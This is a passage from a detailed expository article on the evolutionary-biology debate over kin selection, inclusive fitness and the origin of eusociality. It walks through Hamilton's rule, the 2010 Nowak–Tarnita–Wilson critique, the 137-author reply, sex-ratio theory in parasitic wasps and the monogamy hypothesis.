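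The flaw is that a colony also raises brothers. As the first section showed, a worker's low relatedness to them cancels the advantage when the sexes are equally common. Workers might avoid this by raising more sisters than brothers. With three sisters for every brother, their average relatedness to the young they raise would be 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.625, which is more than their relatedness of 1/2 to their own offspring. But *Extended haplodiploidy hypothesis* (Rautiala, Helanterä and Puurtinen, 2019) explains why this advantage also seems to disappear once the whole population has three females for every male. Every offspring has a mother, and every female has a father, so when males are scarce, each male contributes more to later generations than each female does. At this ratio each male is worth three females, so a sister counts for 3/4 and a brother for 3 × 1/4 = 3/4. A female's own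 offspring, in the same sex ratio, also average 3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 3/2 = 3/4.

The distribution of eusociality also fit the haplodiploidy hypothesis poorly. Termites are diploid and so, according to *Termites, hemimetabolous diploid white ants?*, lack the unusually close relatedness between sisters. Biologists later identified other diploid eusocial animals, including naked mole-rats, several sponge-dwelling snapping shrimps, and an Australian beetle that tunnels into living eucalyptus. *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* estimates that eusociality evolved roughly 10 to 20 times, about half of them in diploid species. Most Hymenoptera are solitary despite having the supposedly favourable genetics.

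Workers' unequal relatedness to their sisters and brothers led to a more successful prediction about conflict within colonies. A queen is equally related to her sons and daughters, but workers are more closely related to their sisters and so should favour them. Colonies of some ant species do raise about three females for every male, which the Oxford biologist Andy Gardner cited to The New York Times (2010) as a success of inclusive fitness theory.

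The original idea about haplodiploidy has not disappeared entirely. da Silva (2022), in *Gene dynamics of haplodiploidy favor eusociality in the Hymenoptera*, calls the question unresolved. In da Silva's model, haplodiploidy reduces by 30 per cent the amount of help a worker must provide for eusociality to evolve, provided that the young leaving the first brood remain evenly divided between the sexes. Haplodiploidy would then be one favourable condition among several, which is a much weaker claim than the one that made it famous.

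### Wilson against kin selection

The failure of this hypothesis led Wilson to doubt the larger theory, which biologists often call kin selection, Maynard Smith's term. "It was getting tattered," he told The New York Times. He published *Kin selection as the key to altruism* (2005), subtitled "its rise and fall", and proposed an alternative with the ant specialist Bert Hölldobler in *Eusociality* (2005). They argued that group selection, in which some groups survive or reproduce better than others, holds insect societies together, while selection between individuals pulls them apart. They considered kin selection, narrowly defined, a weak force that could do either, and suggested that close kinship might be more a result of eusociality than a cause of it.

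One of their examples was a carpenter bee that lives in pairs, with one bee acting as queen and the other as worker. According to the Harvard Gazette's *How ant and human societies might grow* (2005), the worker usually stays if she is unrelated to the queen and leaves if she is related. In 2007 Wilson joined David Sloan Wilson, a longtime defender of group selection and no relation, in proposing multilevel selection as the theoretical foundation for sociobiology. Multilevel selection considers selection within and between groups together.

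Wilson gave his fullest account of the insect evidence in *One Giant Leap* (2008), concluding that kin selection among relatives other than parents and offspring "does not play a significant role" in the origin of eusociality. He emphasized ecology instead, noting that every species in the earliest stages of eusociality defends a lasting nest within reach of food. Eusociality evolved at least seven times among the 50,000 to 60,000 known species of stinging wasps, bees and ants, many of which build nests. It is unknown among the more than 70,000 species of parasitic wasps and their relatives, which are also haplodiploid but whose females move from victim to victim laying eggs.

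Wilson thought that some solitary insects needed only a small genetic change to become eusocial. When experimenters force certain solitary bees to share a nest, the bees divide the work, apparently because each avoids a job another is already doing. An allele that merely kept daughters at home could therefore create a working colony. Guards would help a species such as the digger wasp *Ammophila pubescens*, whose females repeatedly open their nests to feed their larvae and lose many eggs to cuckoo flies.

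Wilson also argued that close kinship can harm a colony by reducing its genetic variation. In one harvester ant species, colonies with more genetic variation grow and reproduce much faster, and in a leafcutter ant species, variation improves resistance to a dangerous fungus. But these ants live in large, advanced societies, and Wilson acknowledged that it was an open question whether the same benefits existed when eusociality began.

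### The reply of Foster, Wenseleers and Ratnieks

Foster, Wenseleers and Ratnieks, three specialists in social evolution, had already answered the 2005 articles in February 2006. In *Kin selection is the key to altruism*, they argued that Wilson had confused the theory with one of its applications. Hamilton's rule does not depend on haplodiploidy, and biologists had found evidence of kin selection in vertebrates, which are diploid. The rule also does not make relatedness more important than ecology, because a defensible nest or a dangerous parasite affects b and c. If help is valuable enough, altruism can evolve even when relatedness is low. By this reasoning, the guards that Wilson imagined for *Ammophila* fit the rule well.

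Foster and colleagues also argued that a theory can predict conflict among relatives and still explain their cooperation. Relatives who are not clones share some genetic interests but not all, so one should expect both cooperation and conflict. In *Melipona* bees, for example, more female larvae develop into workers instead of queens when relatedness is higher.

Foster and colleagues' answer on group selection depends on the definition of altruism. Wilson had added a term to Hamilton's rule for the benefits of colony-level selection, and this seemed to allow altruism between non-relatives. Suppose an act produces 10 extra offspring, shared equally among the five members of a group. If the actor gives up 1 offspring, it still gains 1 overall, because its own share is 2. The act therefore spreads even among non-relatives, but it is not altruistic in the strict sense. If the actor gives up 3,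 it loses 1 overall, and the act spreads only if the 8 offspring gained by the others, multiplied by relatedness, exceed that loss, so relatedness must be above 1/8. A sterile worker has no personal share, so its sacrifice can evolve only through relatedness. Foster and colleagues added that models of kin selection and models of selection within and between groups describe the same process in two ways.

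Unrelated ant queens that found a nest together fit this view, because each can benefit directly. The carpenter bees may fit it too, if a subordinate that stays has some chance of breeding. In some ants, relatedness within the vast colonies is now close to zero, but it was positive when their worker caste first evolved.

Part of the disagreement was about the meaning of relatedness. Wilson and Hölldobler meant relatedness through recent common ancestry, whereas Foster and colleagues meant any genetic correlation between individuals, as Hamilton had since 1970. Under the broader meaning, the allele for eusociality that Wilson and Hölldobler proposed works much like a green-beard gene, and carriers that group together are related at that gene whatever their ancestry. The broader meaning makes the theory more general but harder to refute, because altruism in the strict sense then requires relatedness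 under any explanation. The claim that family ties explain insect societies is easier to test, and Foster and colleagues could point out in its support that most eusocial groups are families. They closed by quoting "The answer is kinship," Wilson's own solution to the problem of altruism in 1975.

Dawkins thought Wilson had never properly understood the theory. In *Dawkins on Nowak et al. and kin selection* (Why Evolution Is True, 2011), he complained that *Sociobiology* had already treated kin selection as a kind of group selection, rather than as a logical consequence of selection on genes. Wilson's critics had answered him mostly in words, but his next challenge to the theory was mathematical. Martin Nowak, who was studying the mathematics of evolution at Harvard with Corina Tarnita, read Wilson's 2008 article and contacted him.

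## 2010: the attack by Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson

In August 2010, Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson published *The evolution of eusociality* as a cover article in *Nature*. They argued that inclusive fitness works only under conditions that real populations rarely meet, and that biologists can explain insect societies without it. The article is six pages long and contains little mathematics. A 43-page supplement contains the proofs, a discussion of earlier empirical studies and a model of how a solitary insect becomes eusocial. Tarnita led the work on the proofs.

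Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson recommended what they called standard natural selection theory. They meant specifying a population in full, including who interacts and who competes with whom, and then working out how many offspring each type has. This method does not require dividing an individual's offspring among the neighbours who helped to produce them.

### The proofs

The proofs concern a population of fixed size with two strategies, such as helping and not helping. Offspring usually inherit their parent's strategy but occasionally mutate to the other, so neither strategy disappears permanently. The question is which strategy is more common on average over a very long time. Nowak and his co-authors thought that inclusive fitness theory could at least address this question, but could not describe how gene frequencies change over time.

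Their first result is a condition for one of two strategies to be more common than the other, and it holds for any mutation rate and any strength of selection. Over the long run the average frequency of a strategy stays the same, so the effects of selection and mutation must cancel. Suppose that one per cent of offspring receive a strategy at random, with equal chances of either. Mutation then pulls the share of helpers towards one half. If helpers make up 60 per cent of the population on average, mutation lowers their share by 0.1 percentage points per generation, and selection must raise it by the same amount. Helping is therefore the more common strategy if selection increases it on average, over all the states the population passes through. The condition is less general than it looks, because it assumes clonal reproduction, as Rousset and Lion point out in *Much ado about nothing*. It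 is also hard to use, because one has to know how often the population is in each state, which itself depends on selection.

The supplement assumes weak selection to get a usable result. Under weak selection, all individuals have nearly the same fitness, the two strategies are about equally common, and one can calculate who lives next to whom as if the strategies made no difference. Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson say that inclusive fitness theory needs this assumption too.

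Weak selection means something different in the supplement than in Birch's example of alarm calls. Birch's two variants behaved almost identically, which made the interaction between them negligible. In the supplement, the strategies can be as different as helping and never helping, and only their effects on reproduction are small. Dividing the gains and losses in the opening table by 1,000 gives a loss of 0.005 offspring for the helper, a gain of 0.015 for the partner and a synergy of −0.004. The synergy is still as large relative to the helper's loss as it was before. This kind of weak selection does not make effects additive, so additivity has to be assumed separately.

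Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson argue that inclusive fitness needs two restrictions that the standard method does not. One is that all interactions must be additive and take place between two individuals at a time. Many tasks in an insect colony need several workers at once. Suppose that three ants can together drag home a caterpillar worth six extra offspring to the colony, but that two ants cannot move it. Without any one of the three, the colony loses all six offspring, so each ant can be credited with six, which adds up to eighteen.

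The other restriction is on population structure. Inclusive fitness theory can handle individuals that keep the same neighbours permanently. If neighbours change, it works only if all pairs of individuals compete equally for the chance to reproduce, however far apart they live, and each pair either interacts or does not, with no degrees in between. Animals that spend more time with some companions than with others violate the last condition. Taylor, who uses inclusive fitness himself, partly supports this point in a later review, *Inclusive fitness in finite populations*. He reports that when some positions in a population are better than others, the calculation generally fails unless offspring are weighted by their expected contribution to later generations. Under some rules of reproduction, it can fail even with this weighting.

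In the supplement, Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson prove that the two methods give the same condition when both restrictions hold. Otherwise, inclusive fitness either does not exist or gives the wrong criterion. They ask why anyone should keep a theory that covers a few cases when another covers all of them and gives the same answers in those few. This is a serious argument against using inclusive fitness to make exact predictions. It is weaker against biologists who want only the approximate direction of selection on small differences in behaviour, for whom Birch's version of weak selection is the relevant one.

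### "Hamilton's rule almost never holds"

The heading is theirs, and the argument for it is narrower than it sounds. In many models with weak selection, the condition for helping to prevail has the form αb > βc, where α and β depend on how the population is arranged. Dividing by βb gives

"something" > c/b,

where "something" is α/β. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, had already treated kin selection as only one of five mechanisms by which cooperation can evolve. In the 2010 article, the inequality counts as Hamilton's rule only if the "something" turns out to be relatedness, which the authors define as

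R = (Q − Q̄)/(1 − Q̄).

Q is the average relatedness of two individuals that interact, and Q̄ is the average in the whole population. If Q = 0.6 and Q̄ = 0.2, then R = 0.4/0.8 = 1/2. This is the same calculation as for the full siblings in the first section.

The supplement compares two models in which R is practically 1 but helping fares differently. In both, individuals live in a long row and reproduce by cloning, so neighbours are nearly always copies of each other. Each helper incurs a cost c and gives half of a benefit b to each of its two neighbours. In one model, a birth comes first. Individuals with higher payoffs are more likely to reproduce, and the offspring displaces a random neighbour of its parent. In the other, a death comes first, and the two neighbours of the empty place compete to fill it.

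In this example, c = 1, b = 4, and relatedness falls by 0.01 with each step along the row. The table shows how one helper affects everyone's reproduction. Each column has its own scale because only the sign of the total matters.

| Individual | Relatedness to the helper | Effect if a birth comes first | Effect if a death comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The helper | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| Each neighbour | 0.99 | +2.5 | +1 |
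| Each individual two places away | 0.98 | −1 | +0.5 |
| Each individual three places away | 0.97 | 0 | −1 |
| Total, weighted by relatedness | | −0.01 | +0.02 |

If a birth comes first, helping loses because the neighbours' extra offspring displace the helper and other close relatives. The total is −0.01 × c whatever the benefit. If a death comes first, a helper does not compete directly with the neighbours it helps. The total is then 0.01 × (b − 2c), so helping wins if b is more than twice c. The "something" is 1/2, although the relatedness of neighbours is nearly 1. In a large population that mixes freely, R is 0 and helping loses, as it does in the birth-first row. Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson conclude that measurements of relatedness are hard to interpret without a full model of the population.

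The totals in the same table, which weight every effect by relatedness as Hamilton prescribed, give the right answer in both versions. Hamilton's rule fails only if b and c are the direct benefit and cost of the act, before the effects of competition are counted. Rousset and Lion object that Hamilton never meant b and c in that sense. In *Nowak et al. reply* (2011), Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson qualified their claim, saying that the rule almost never holds "if cost and benefit are parameters of individual actions". They said that broader definitions of b and c, meant to rescue the rule, would depend on the whole population and explain nothing. The 2010 claim is correct if a biologist measures the direct cost and benefit of an act and compares their ratio with relatedness, but it does not refute Hamilton's method of adding up all the effects.

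### A second way of accounting

Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson dispute the claim, often made by defenders of inclusive fitness, that it is the simpler method. They argue that it seems simple only when one leaves out the competitors. In the death-first row, a helper helps two neighbours but changes the reproduction of seven individuals, including itself. A correct inclusive fitness calculation has to include all seven, so it requires the same information as the standard method.

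Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson also argue that inclusive fitness theory makes no predictions of its own. Where it applies, it differs from the standard theory only in which individuals the offspring are credited to, so no observation could support one over the other. The journalist Zimmer (2010) quoted Nowak comparing inclusive fitness theory to an epicycle, one of the extra circles that ancient astronomers added to the planets' orbits, and saying that "the world is much simpler without it."

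Most studies presented as support for inclusive fitness measure relatedness and look for a correlation with social behaviour. According to the article, a proper test would derive the inclusive fitness condition for the particular population and measure every quantity in that condition, which nobody had done. This standard is severe, and any exact model of a wild population would also have trouble meeting it.

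A method of accounting can still be useful if it leads biologists to hypotheses they would not otherwise have thought of. Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson concede that inclusive fitness had offered explanations for colonies' sex ratios and for conflicts among colony members. But they call the theory's output over four decades "meagre", and credit most of what biologists had learned about castes, communication and colony life to research that did not use the theory.

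### The evidence from insects

The article's empirical case extends Wilson's earlier one. It relies on the collapse of the haplodiploidy hypothesis and on how rarely closely related animals become eusocial. Wilson had cited the parasitic wasps and their relatives, some 70,000 haplodiploid species, none of them eusocial. The article adds 4,000 known species of sawflies and horntails, none of which is eusocial either, although their larvae often gather in dense, cooperative groups. Animals that reproduce by cloning have the highest possible relatedness, but among them only the gall-making aphids are known to have become eusocial.

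Kinship can also have disadvantages. Wilson had cited harvester and leafcutter ants as examples, and the article adds honeybees, in which genetic diversity within a colony improves resistance to disease and keeps the temperature of the nest more stable. Diversity also stabilizes nest temperature in *Formica* ants. In another harvester ant, genetic differences among workers affect which subcaste they tend to join, which may sharpen the division of labour, though no one had yet tested this. Colonies can also suffer if workers favour their closest kin within the nest, or if close relatives mate.

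These observations show that high relatedness is not enough for eusociality and that more relatedness is not always better. Neither conclusion contradicts Hamilton's rule, which also depends on b and c. The observations would be stronger evidence against kin selection if eusociality had also arisen among non-relatives, but critics soon replied that it never had.

### From a nest to a colony

Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson offer a sequence of five stages in place of kinship, beginning with the formation of groups. Groups may form when animals gather where nest sites or food are concentrated, when offspring stay with their parents, or when flocks follow leaders to feeding grounds. Members need not be related. For example, unrelated colonies of the termite *Zootermopsis angusticollis* fight repeatedly and end up as one large colony with a single royal pair.

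In the second stage, a species acquires other traits that happen to make eusociality easier to evolve. These traits spread because they benefit solitary individuals. The most important is the defended nest near food that Wilson had emphasized in 2008, especially if it takes a lot of effort to build. Some beetles of the genus *Pselaphacus* lead their larvae to fungi to feed, but parental care without such a nest seems never to have given rise to eusociality.

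Another helpful trait is progressive provisioning. Many solitary wasps stock a nest with paralysed prey, lay an egg, seal the nest and leave. In species with progressive provisioning, the mother returns to feed or guard the larva until it matures, so she may still be there when her daughters become adults. The article also explains why solitary bees divide the work when experimenters force them to share a nest. Each bee starts a task when the need for it passes a threshold that differs from bee to bee. The bee with the lowest threshold starts first, so the others are not needed for that task and turn to something else.

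The third stage is the mutation Wilson had proposed in 2008, which keeps offspring at the nest by switching off the behaviour of leaving. Nobody had identified such a gene, but Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson point to two comparable changes in ants. More than 110 million years ago, the earliest ants or their wasp ancestors evolved the ability to switch off wing development in response to diet or some other condition, which produced wingless workers. In the fire ant, variants of the gene *Gp-9* weaken workers' ability to recognize strangers, and colonies with these variants have merged into continuous populations across much of the southern United States.

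In the fourth stage, once mother and daughters live together, selection can act on traits that arise from their interaction, such as joint defence against predators, parasites and rival colonies. Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson acknowledged that biologists had hardly begun to study this stage. In the fifth stage, competition between colonies shapes the elaborate castes and life cycles of advanced societies.

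Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson regard kinship as more a consequence of eusociality than a cause, as Wilson and Hölldobler did in 2005. They write that living in families can speed up the spread of a gene for staying at the nest, but that the cause is the advantage the nest provides.

### A gene that keeps daughters at home

The supplement models the third stage. In a solitary, haplodiploid insect with progressive provisioning, daughters with two copies of a mutant allele *a* stay with probability q and become workers. All *AA* and *Aa* daughters leave, as do all males. An *aa* daughter needs the allele from both parents, so a female can have workers only if she carries *a* and mates with an *a* male. Half of her daughters are then *aa* if she is *Aa*, and all of them if she is *aa*. Such matings are rare at first. If one per cent of the alleles in the population are *a*, only about one mating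 in 5,000 can produce workers.

The queen's birth rate and death rate depend on the size of her colony. With workers to find food, she can stay at home, where she lays more eggs and is less exposed to predators. The model follows the number of colonies of each size as daughters stay or leave and as workers and queens die.

Liao, Rong and Queller (2015), in *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality*, reproduced a simpler version from the supplement, in which mothers and daughters are genetically identical. A lone queen produces 0.5 daughters per unit of time and dies at a rate of 0.1. One worker changes neither rate. Two workers, making a colony of three, raise her birth rate to 4 and cut her death rate to 0.01, and additional workers have no further effect. Workers die at a rate of 0.1. With this eightfold increase in the birth rate, the eusocial type replaces the solitary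 type for some values of q, but with smaller increases it does not. If q is too low, colonies seldom reach the necessary size, and if it is too high, too few daughters leave to found new ones.

The haplodiploid model gave the same general result. Eusociality evolves only if the queen's advantages are large and already present in small colonies, and if q lies within a range that is sometimes narrow. Once the eusocial allele is common, it resists the solitary allele more easily than it spreads when rare. Tarnita told the Harvard Gazette, in *The ties that bind*, that eusociality is difficult to reach but "very stable once it is established", which would explain why it has arisen so rarely. According to the same announcement, some ant queens live for 25 years or more in a colony but only a few months alone. This shows how large the advantage can become in advanced societies, but the model requires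 a large advantage when the queen has only a few workers.

How difficult the first step is depends heavily on the number of workers required. Nowak and Allen (2015), in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant for the Evolution of Eusociality*, quote the supplement's formula for the most favourable case, in which a single worker provides the whole benefit and workers never die. If B and D are the queen's birth and death rates with help, and B₀ and D₀ her rates without it, the eusocial type can win if

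B − 2D > 2(B₀ − D₀).

The factor of 2 arises because the first daughter's choice is between leaving, which results in two queens without help, and staying, which results in one queen with help. Staying is therefore favored only if a queen with help contributes more than twice as much to the growth of her line as a queen without it. With the death rates above, B must exceed 0.82, which is about 1.6 times the solitary rate instead of eight times. The claim that eusociality is hard to evolve thus depends heavily on the assumption that the first worker is useless.

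### Workers as extensions of the queen

Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson think Hamilton's theory creates a paradox where none exists by starting with the worker and trying to explain why she raises another individual's offspring. In their model, two alleles compete, and one spreads if queens that carry it and have workers reproduce fast enough. The workers' properties depend on the queen's genes and on those in the sperm she has stored, so the workers are not independent parties playing a game of cooperation with her. Daughters who leave are not cheats, since the colony can reproduce only through them. The supplement compares workers to "robots" that the queen builds, and treats the colony as the only level at which selection acts.

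This view is supported by the fact that the same genes usually produce either a queen or a worker, depending on conditions. But the model fits the comparison with robots less well than Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson suggest. As Liao and colleagues observe, the genes that decide whether a daughter stays are her own, not her mother's. An *Aa* queen with an *a* mate has some daughters who may stay and others who always leave, and in the model she cannot choose between them. Treating the colony as the only level of selection also goes against Wilson's earlier view that selection within colonies opposes selection between them.

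The model is also the basis for the article's statement that relatedness "does not drive the evolution of eusociality". The supplement's argument, which Nowak and Allen repeat, compares thousands of hypothetical solitary species in which the mutation arises, all with haplodiploid genetics and progressive provisioning. Mothers and daughters are equally related in all of them, yet only some of the species become eusocial, so the difference must lie in the queens' birth and death rates. This validly explains why one such species becomes eusocial and another does not, but it doesn't show what would happen if the nestmates were less closely related, because relatedness never varies in the model. Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson wrote in their 2011 reply that they did not consider relatedness unimportant, since it is one aspect of population structure.

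### Gene frequencies and design

Almost everything in the 2010 article concerns which genes spread, the first of the two questions in the dispute. The proofs identify the strategy that is more common in the long run, and the model of eusociality compares the growth of two alleles. Neither addresses the second question, what a worker, a queen or any other organism appears designed to do. The article cites other work by Grafen but not his 2006 proof about maximization, which was the most developed answer to the second question at the time.

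In answering their critics, Nowak and colleagues briefly argued that there is "no support for the claim that evolution maximizes inclusive fitness", and that nobody had stated clearly in mathematical terms what was supposed to be maximized and in which process. Grafen had given such a statement, though only for additive effects. Nowak and colleagues' point about additivity does bear on design, however. If no one can divide the six offspring gained from the caterpillar among the three ants that caught it, an ant has no definite inclusive fitness in Hamilton's sense, and so cannot be maximizing it.

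The standard theory does not fill this gap by itself. A count of offspring can predict which gene spreads without showing what the organisms appear designed to maximize, as with the paired clones in the first section. The idea that workers are extensions of the queen suggests that a colony is designed to maximize her reproduction, but Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson offered no proof of this comparable to Grafen's links between gene frequencies and optimal strategies.

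## 2011 to 2015: the letter of 137 authors and the retesting of the 2010 model

In March 2011, *Nature* published five comments on the 2010 article by Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson, along with their reply. All five defended inclusive fitness. *Inclusive fitness theory and eusociality* (Abbot, Abe and colleagues, 2011) had by far the most signatories, 137 researchers from about a hundred institutions. They argued that inclusive fitness is part of the standard theory of natural selection, does not need the restrictive assumptions listed in the 2010 article, and has been very productive in research.

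In another comment, Herre and Wcislo criticized the article's use of evidence from halictid bees, a family with both solitary and social species. Nowak and colleagues admitted they should have written that bees stock each cell with food in advance, whereas some other insects feed their larvae as they grow. They held their position on everything else.

The biologist Jerry Coyne, one of the 137, wrote in *Big dust-up about kin selection* (Why Evolution Is True, 2011) that it was "telling" that nearly every major figure in the field had opposed the article. The signatories included Charnov, who named Hamilton's rule, and Grafen, and ranged from field zoologists to an applied mathematician and a philosopher. The list shows what specialists thought, but the number of people who reject a proof's conclusion doesn't determine whether the proof is correct. Many of the signatories also used inclusive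 fitness in their own work, which made them well informed but gave them a stake in the outcome.

The signatories also did not agree about everything. Okasha later argued that Grafen's results do not show that selection tends to produce well-designed organisms, and Taylor later reviewed cases in which the inclusive fitness calculation fails. Nonacs (2019), in *Hamilton's rule is essential but insufficient for understanding monogamy's role in social evolution*, points out that the theory's defenders had not identified any errors in the mathematics of the studies they criticized. They mostly objected to the conclusions Nowak and his co-authors drew from it.

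### What design is for

Abbot and colleagues rejected the contrast that Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson had drawn between inclusive fitness and "standard natural selection theory". In their view, natural selection explains why organisms look designed, and inclusive fitness theory explains "what this design is for". They held that selection leads organisms to become adapted as if to maximize their inclusive fitness.

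This answers the second question in the dispute, which the 2010 article had hardly addressed. For instance, the article's model does not show whether a worker that stays at the nest should look designed to favour her sisters over her brothers, or to lay her own eggs. The two sides were therefore arguing partly about different things.

The signatories made the claim about design more confidently than the evidence allowed. They cited Hamilton's papers and Grafen's 2006 proof, but did not mention that Grafen had assumed additive effects. They did claim that inclusive fitness theory needs neither additivity nor weak selection, but they based this on generalized versions of Hamilton's rule, which concern changes in gene frequency and so could not extend Grafen's proof about maximization.

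The two sides disagreed less about prediction than their language suggests. Abbot and colleagues wrote that inclusive fitness gives the same predictions as other methods. Nowak and colleagues replied that it is a special case of the standard theory and "makes no independent predictions". Both statements imply that the methods agree wherever both apply. The two sides still disagreed about how often inclusive fitness applies and whether it is useful when it does.

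Abbot and colleagues thought inclusive fitness theory useful because it yields testable predictions even when nobody knows which genes affect a behaviour. The 2010 model, by comparison, assumes that a single gene controls both staying at the nest and helping, and that queens mate once.

### Why some wasps have few sons

Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson had called the output of inclusive fitness theory "meagre". Abbot and colleagues answered with a list of 16 research areas in which the theory had guided both observations and experiments, including alarm calls, cannibalism and the virulence of parasites. The only one they discussed in detail was sex allocation, the division of reproductive effort between sons and daughters.

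In a large population that mates at random, parents should invest about equally in the two sexes, because the rarer sex has more offspring per head. Hamilton realized in 1967 that this changes when relatives compete for mates. Many parasitic wasps lay their eggs in or on another insect. The young mate with one another there, and then the males die and the females fly away. If one wasp laid all the eggs in a host, her sons compete only with each other for mates, so she needs only enough sons to fertilize her daughters.

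If two unrelated wasps share the host, each also needs sons to compete for the other's daughters. Suppose each has 20 offspring. A mother passes on her genes through her daughters and through the females her sons mate with. A daughter who mates with a brother counts twice, because both her eggs and the sperm she has stored carry the mother's genes.

| Her sons and daughters | The other wasp's sons and daughters | Her daughters | Females her sons fertilize | Total |
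|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 5 and 15 | 10 and 10 | 15 | 8.3 | 23.3 |
| 5 and 15 | 5 and 15 | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| 4 and 16 | 5 and 15 | 16 | 13.8 | 29.8 |
| 6 and 14 | 5 and 15 | 14 | 15.8 | 29.8 |

When both wasps have equal numbers of sons and daughters, either can gain by having fewer sons. Once both have five sons, neither gains by changing. Gardner and Hardy (2020), in *Adjustment of sex allocation to co-foundress number and kinship under local mate competition*, give Hamilton's general formula for n unrelated mothers. In a diploid species, the best proportion of sons is

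(n − 1)/(2n).

The proportion of sons is 1/4 for two mothers and 1/3 for three, and it approaches 1/2 as the number of mothers grows. For a lone mother the formula gives zero, which means just enough sons to fertilize all her daughters. Ants, bees and wasps can adjust the proportion easily, because a mother has a son by leaving an egg unfertilized. The formula for such haplodiploid species differs slightly under inbreeding.

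Nowak and colleagues replied that a precise understanding of sex ratios comes from population genetics and does not require inclusive fitness. Zimmer found it odd that they neither explained this nor cited a paper that did. The table shows that Nowak and colleagues had a point, since it only counts the routes by which each mother's genes reach the next generation and gives no weight to relatedness. Rodrigues and Gardner (2015) observe in *Simultaneous failure of two sex-allocation invariants* that sex allocation connects kin selection, group selection and game theory. A wasp that has the predicted number of sons is evidence that competition between relatives matters, but it doesn't favor one way of calculating the effect over another.

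Inclusive fitness can still make a prediction easier to find. If the two wasps are sisters, the males that lose matings to a mother's sons are her nephews, so each extra son is worth less to her. Gardner and Hardy calculated that, without inbreeding, two diploid sisters should make 1/8 of their offspring male, half the proportion for unrelated mothers. Frank had already obtained an equivalent general result by a different method, which Gardner and Hardy describe as longer and less accessible.

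### How well do the predictions fit?

According to Abbot and colleagues, the theory had explained up to 96 per cent of the variance in sex ratios in studies across species, and up to 66 per cent within species. These percentages measure how much better a theory predicts the values than guessing the average each time, with 100 per cent meaning that every prediction is exact. For comparison, Abbot and colleagues gave an average of 5.4 per cent for all studies in ecology and evolution.

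The comparison is less fair than it looks, because it sets the best results in one field against an average for many. Møller and Jennions (2002) pooled 43 meta-analyses in *How much variance can be explained by ecologists and evolutionary biologists?* and found that the main factor of interest explained between 2.5 and 5.4 per cent of the variance on average, depending on the method of analysis. The 5.4 per cent in the comparison matches the top of that range. Peek, Leffler and colleagues (2003), in *How Much Variance is Explained by Ecologists?*, objected that this measured how well a single factor works across many species and places. In individual studies from five journals, they found that the statistical models explained about half the variation. Sex-allocation theory's best results are impressive by either standard, but their advantage over ordinary research is much smaller than 96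 to 5.

Some of its results are also much weaker. Researchers put one to eight females of the wasp *Goniozus nephantidis* on a host. About 10 per cent of the offspring were male when the mother was alone or the mothers were sisters, and about 40 per cent when the mothers were unrelated. Kin selection predicts a difference in this direction. But Gardner and Hardy's model explained only 9 per cent of the variation among the 123 broods, and it fit best with no inbreeding, which is unlikely in this species. Hamilton's older formula for haplodiploid species, which ignores whether the mothers are sisters, did worse than using the average. In another group of wasps, *Sclerodermus*, broods stay extremely female-biased even when several mothers share a host. Lehtonen, Malabusini and colleagues (2023) extended the theory to explain this in *Individual- and group-level sex ratios under local mate competition*,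 proposing that a few dominant mothers produce most of the males.

A comparison of many species supports the theory better than these cases do. West, Shuker and Sheldon (2005), in *Sex-ratio adjustment when relatives interact*, found that animals adjust their sex ratios more in response to interactions between relatives than to other conditions. Vertebrates whose sex depends on chromosomes adjusted their sex ratios less than haplodiploid invertebrates did.

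None of this met Nowak and colleagues' demand for exact inclusive fitness calculations. Coyne replied in Why Evolution Is True that biologists can make good predictions without them. In the wasps, for example, anyone who knows how many mothers share a host can predict whether the proportion of sons will rise or fall.

### The monogamy hypothesis

Abbot and colleagues also claimed that inclusive fitness theory had explained why eusociality evolved only in monogamous lineages. Jacobus Boomsma and eight co-authors devoted a separate comment to this claim and presented it as a refutation of the 2010 article.

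The reasoning follows from Hamilton's rule. If a queen mates with only one male in her life and the colony raises equal numbers of both sexes, a worker's average relatedness to her siblings is 1/2, the same as to her own offspring. Selection then favors helping if she can raise even slightly more siblings than offspring. If the queen mates with two males who father equal shares of the brood, half of the worker's siblings are only half-siblings, and the average falls to 3/8. The worker must then raise at least a third more young by helping than by breeding. With many fathers, the average approaches 1/4, and she must raise almost twice as many.

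Biologists have tested the hypothesis by mapping the mating habits of living species onto family trees and inferring those of their ancestors. Nonacs reports that the ancestors of social bees, wasps and ants, cooperatively breeding birds and social mammals most probably mated singly, or at least with low promiscuity. This is stronger evidence than the fact that eusocial animals live in families, because daughters who stay at home will form families under any theory, including Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson's, but that theory gave no particular reason to expect the mothers to have mated only once.

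Nowak and Allen object that many species with single mating remain solitary, so relatedness cannot explain why a few became eusocial. Under the hypothesis, however, single mating was necessary for eusociality but not sufficient. A more difficult problem is that many social lineages later evolved multiple mating, which lowered relatedness within their groups, yet Nonacs knows of no recorded increase in conflict. Supporters of the hypothesis assume that workers in advanced societies can't regain the ability to breed as queens do. Nonacs doubts this, because sterile workers carry the same genes for reproduction as queens, and mutations that restore fertility should spread once relatedness falls.

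Mathematical models also give conflicting results on whether single mating favours helping. In 2011 Nonacs found that multiple mating usually favours helping, while Fromhage and Kokko found the opposite with an almost identical model. The results differed because the two models treat the mother's death differently. In Nonacs's model, a surviving helper takes over the nest and breeds, so staying brings a direct benefit that does not depend on relatedness to siblings. In Fromhage and Kokko's model, the whole group dies with the mother. When Nonacs removed nest inheritance, the two models gave the same results.

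A similar dispute followed over workers that cannot mate but can lay unfertilized eggs, which become sons. Olejarz, Nowak and colleagues found in 2015 that, in some cases, an allele making such workers sterile can spread only if queens mate several times. Davies and Gardner extended the analysis in 2018 to alleles with intermediate effects and to a wider range of conditions. They found no case in which sterility required multiple mating, and in many cases the number of mates made no difference.

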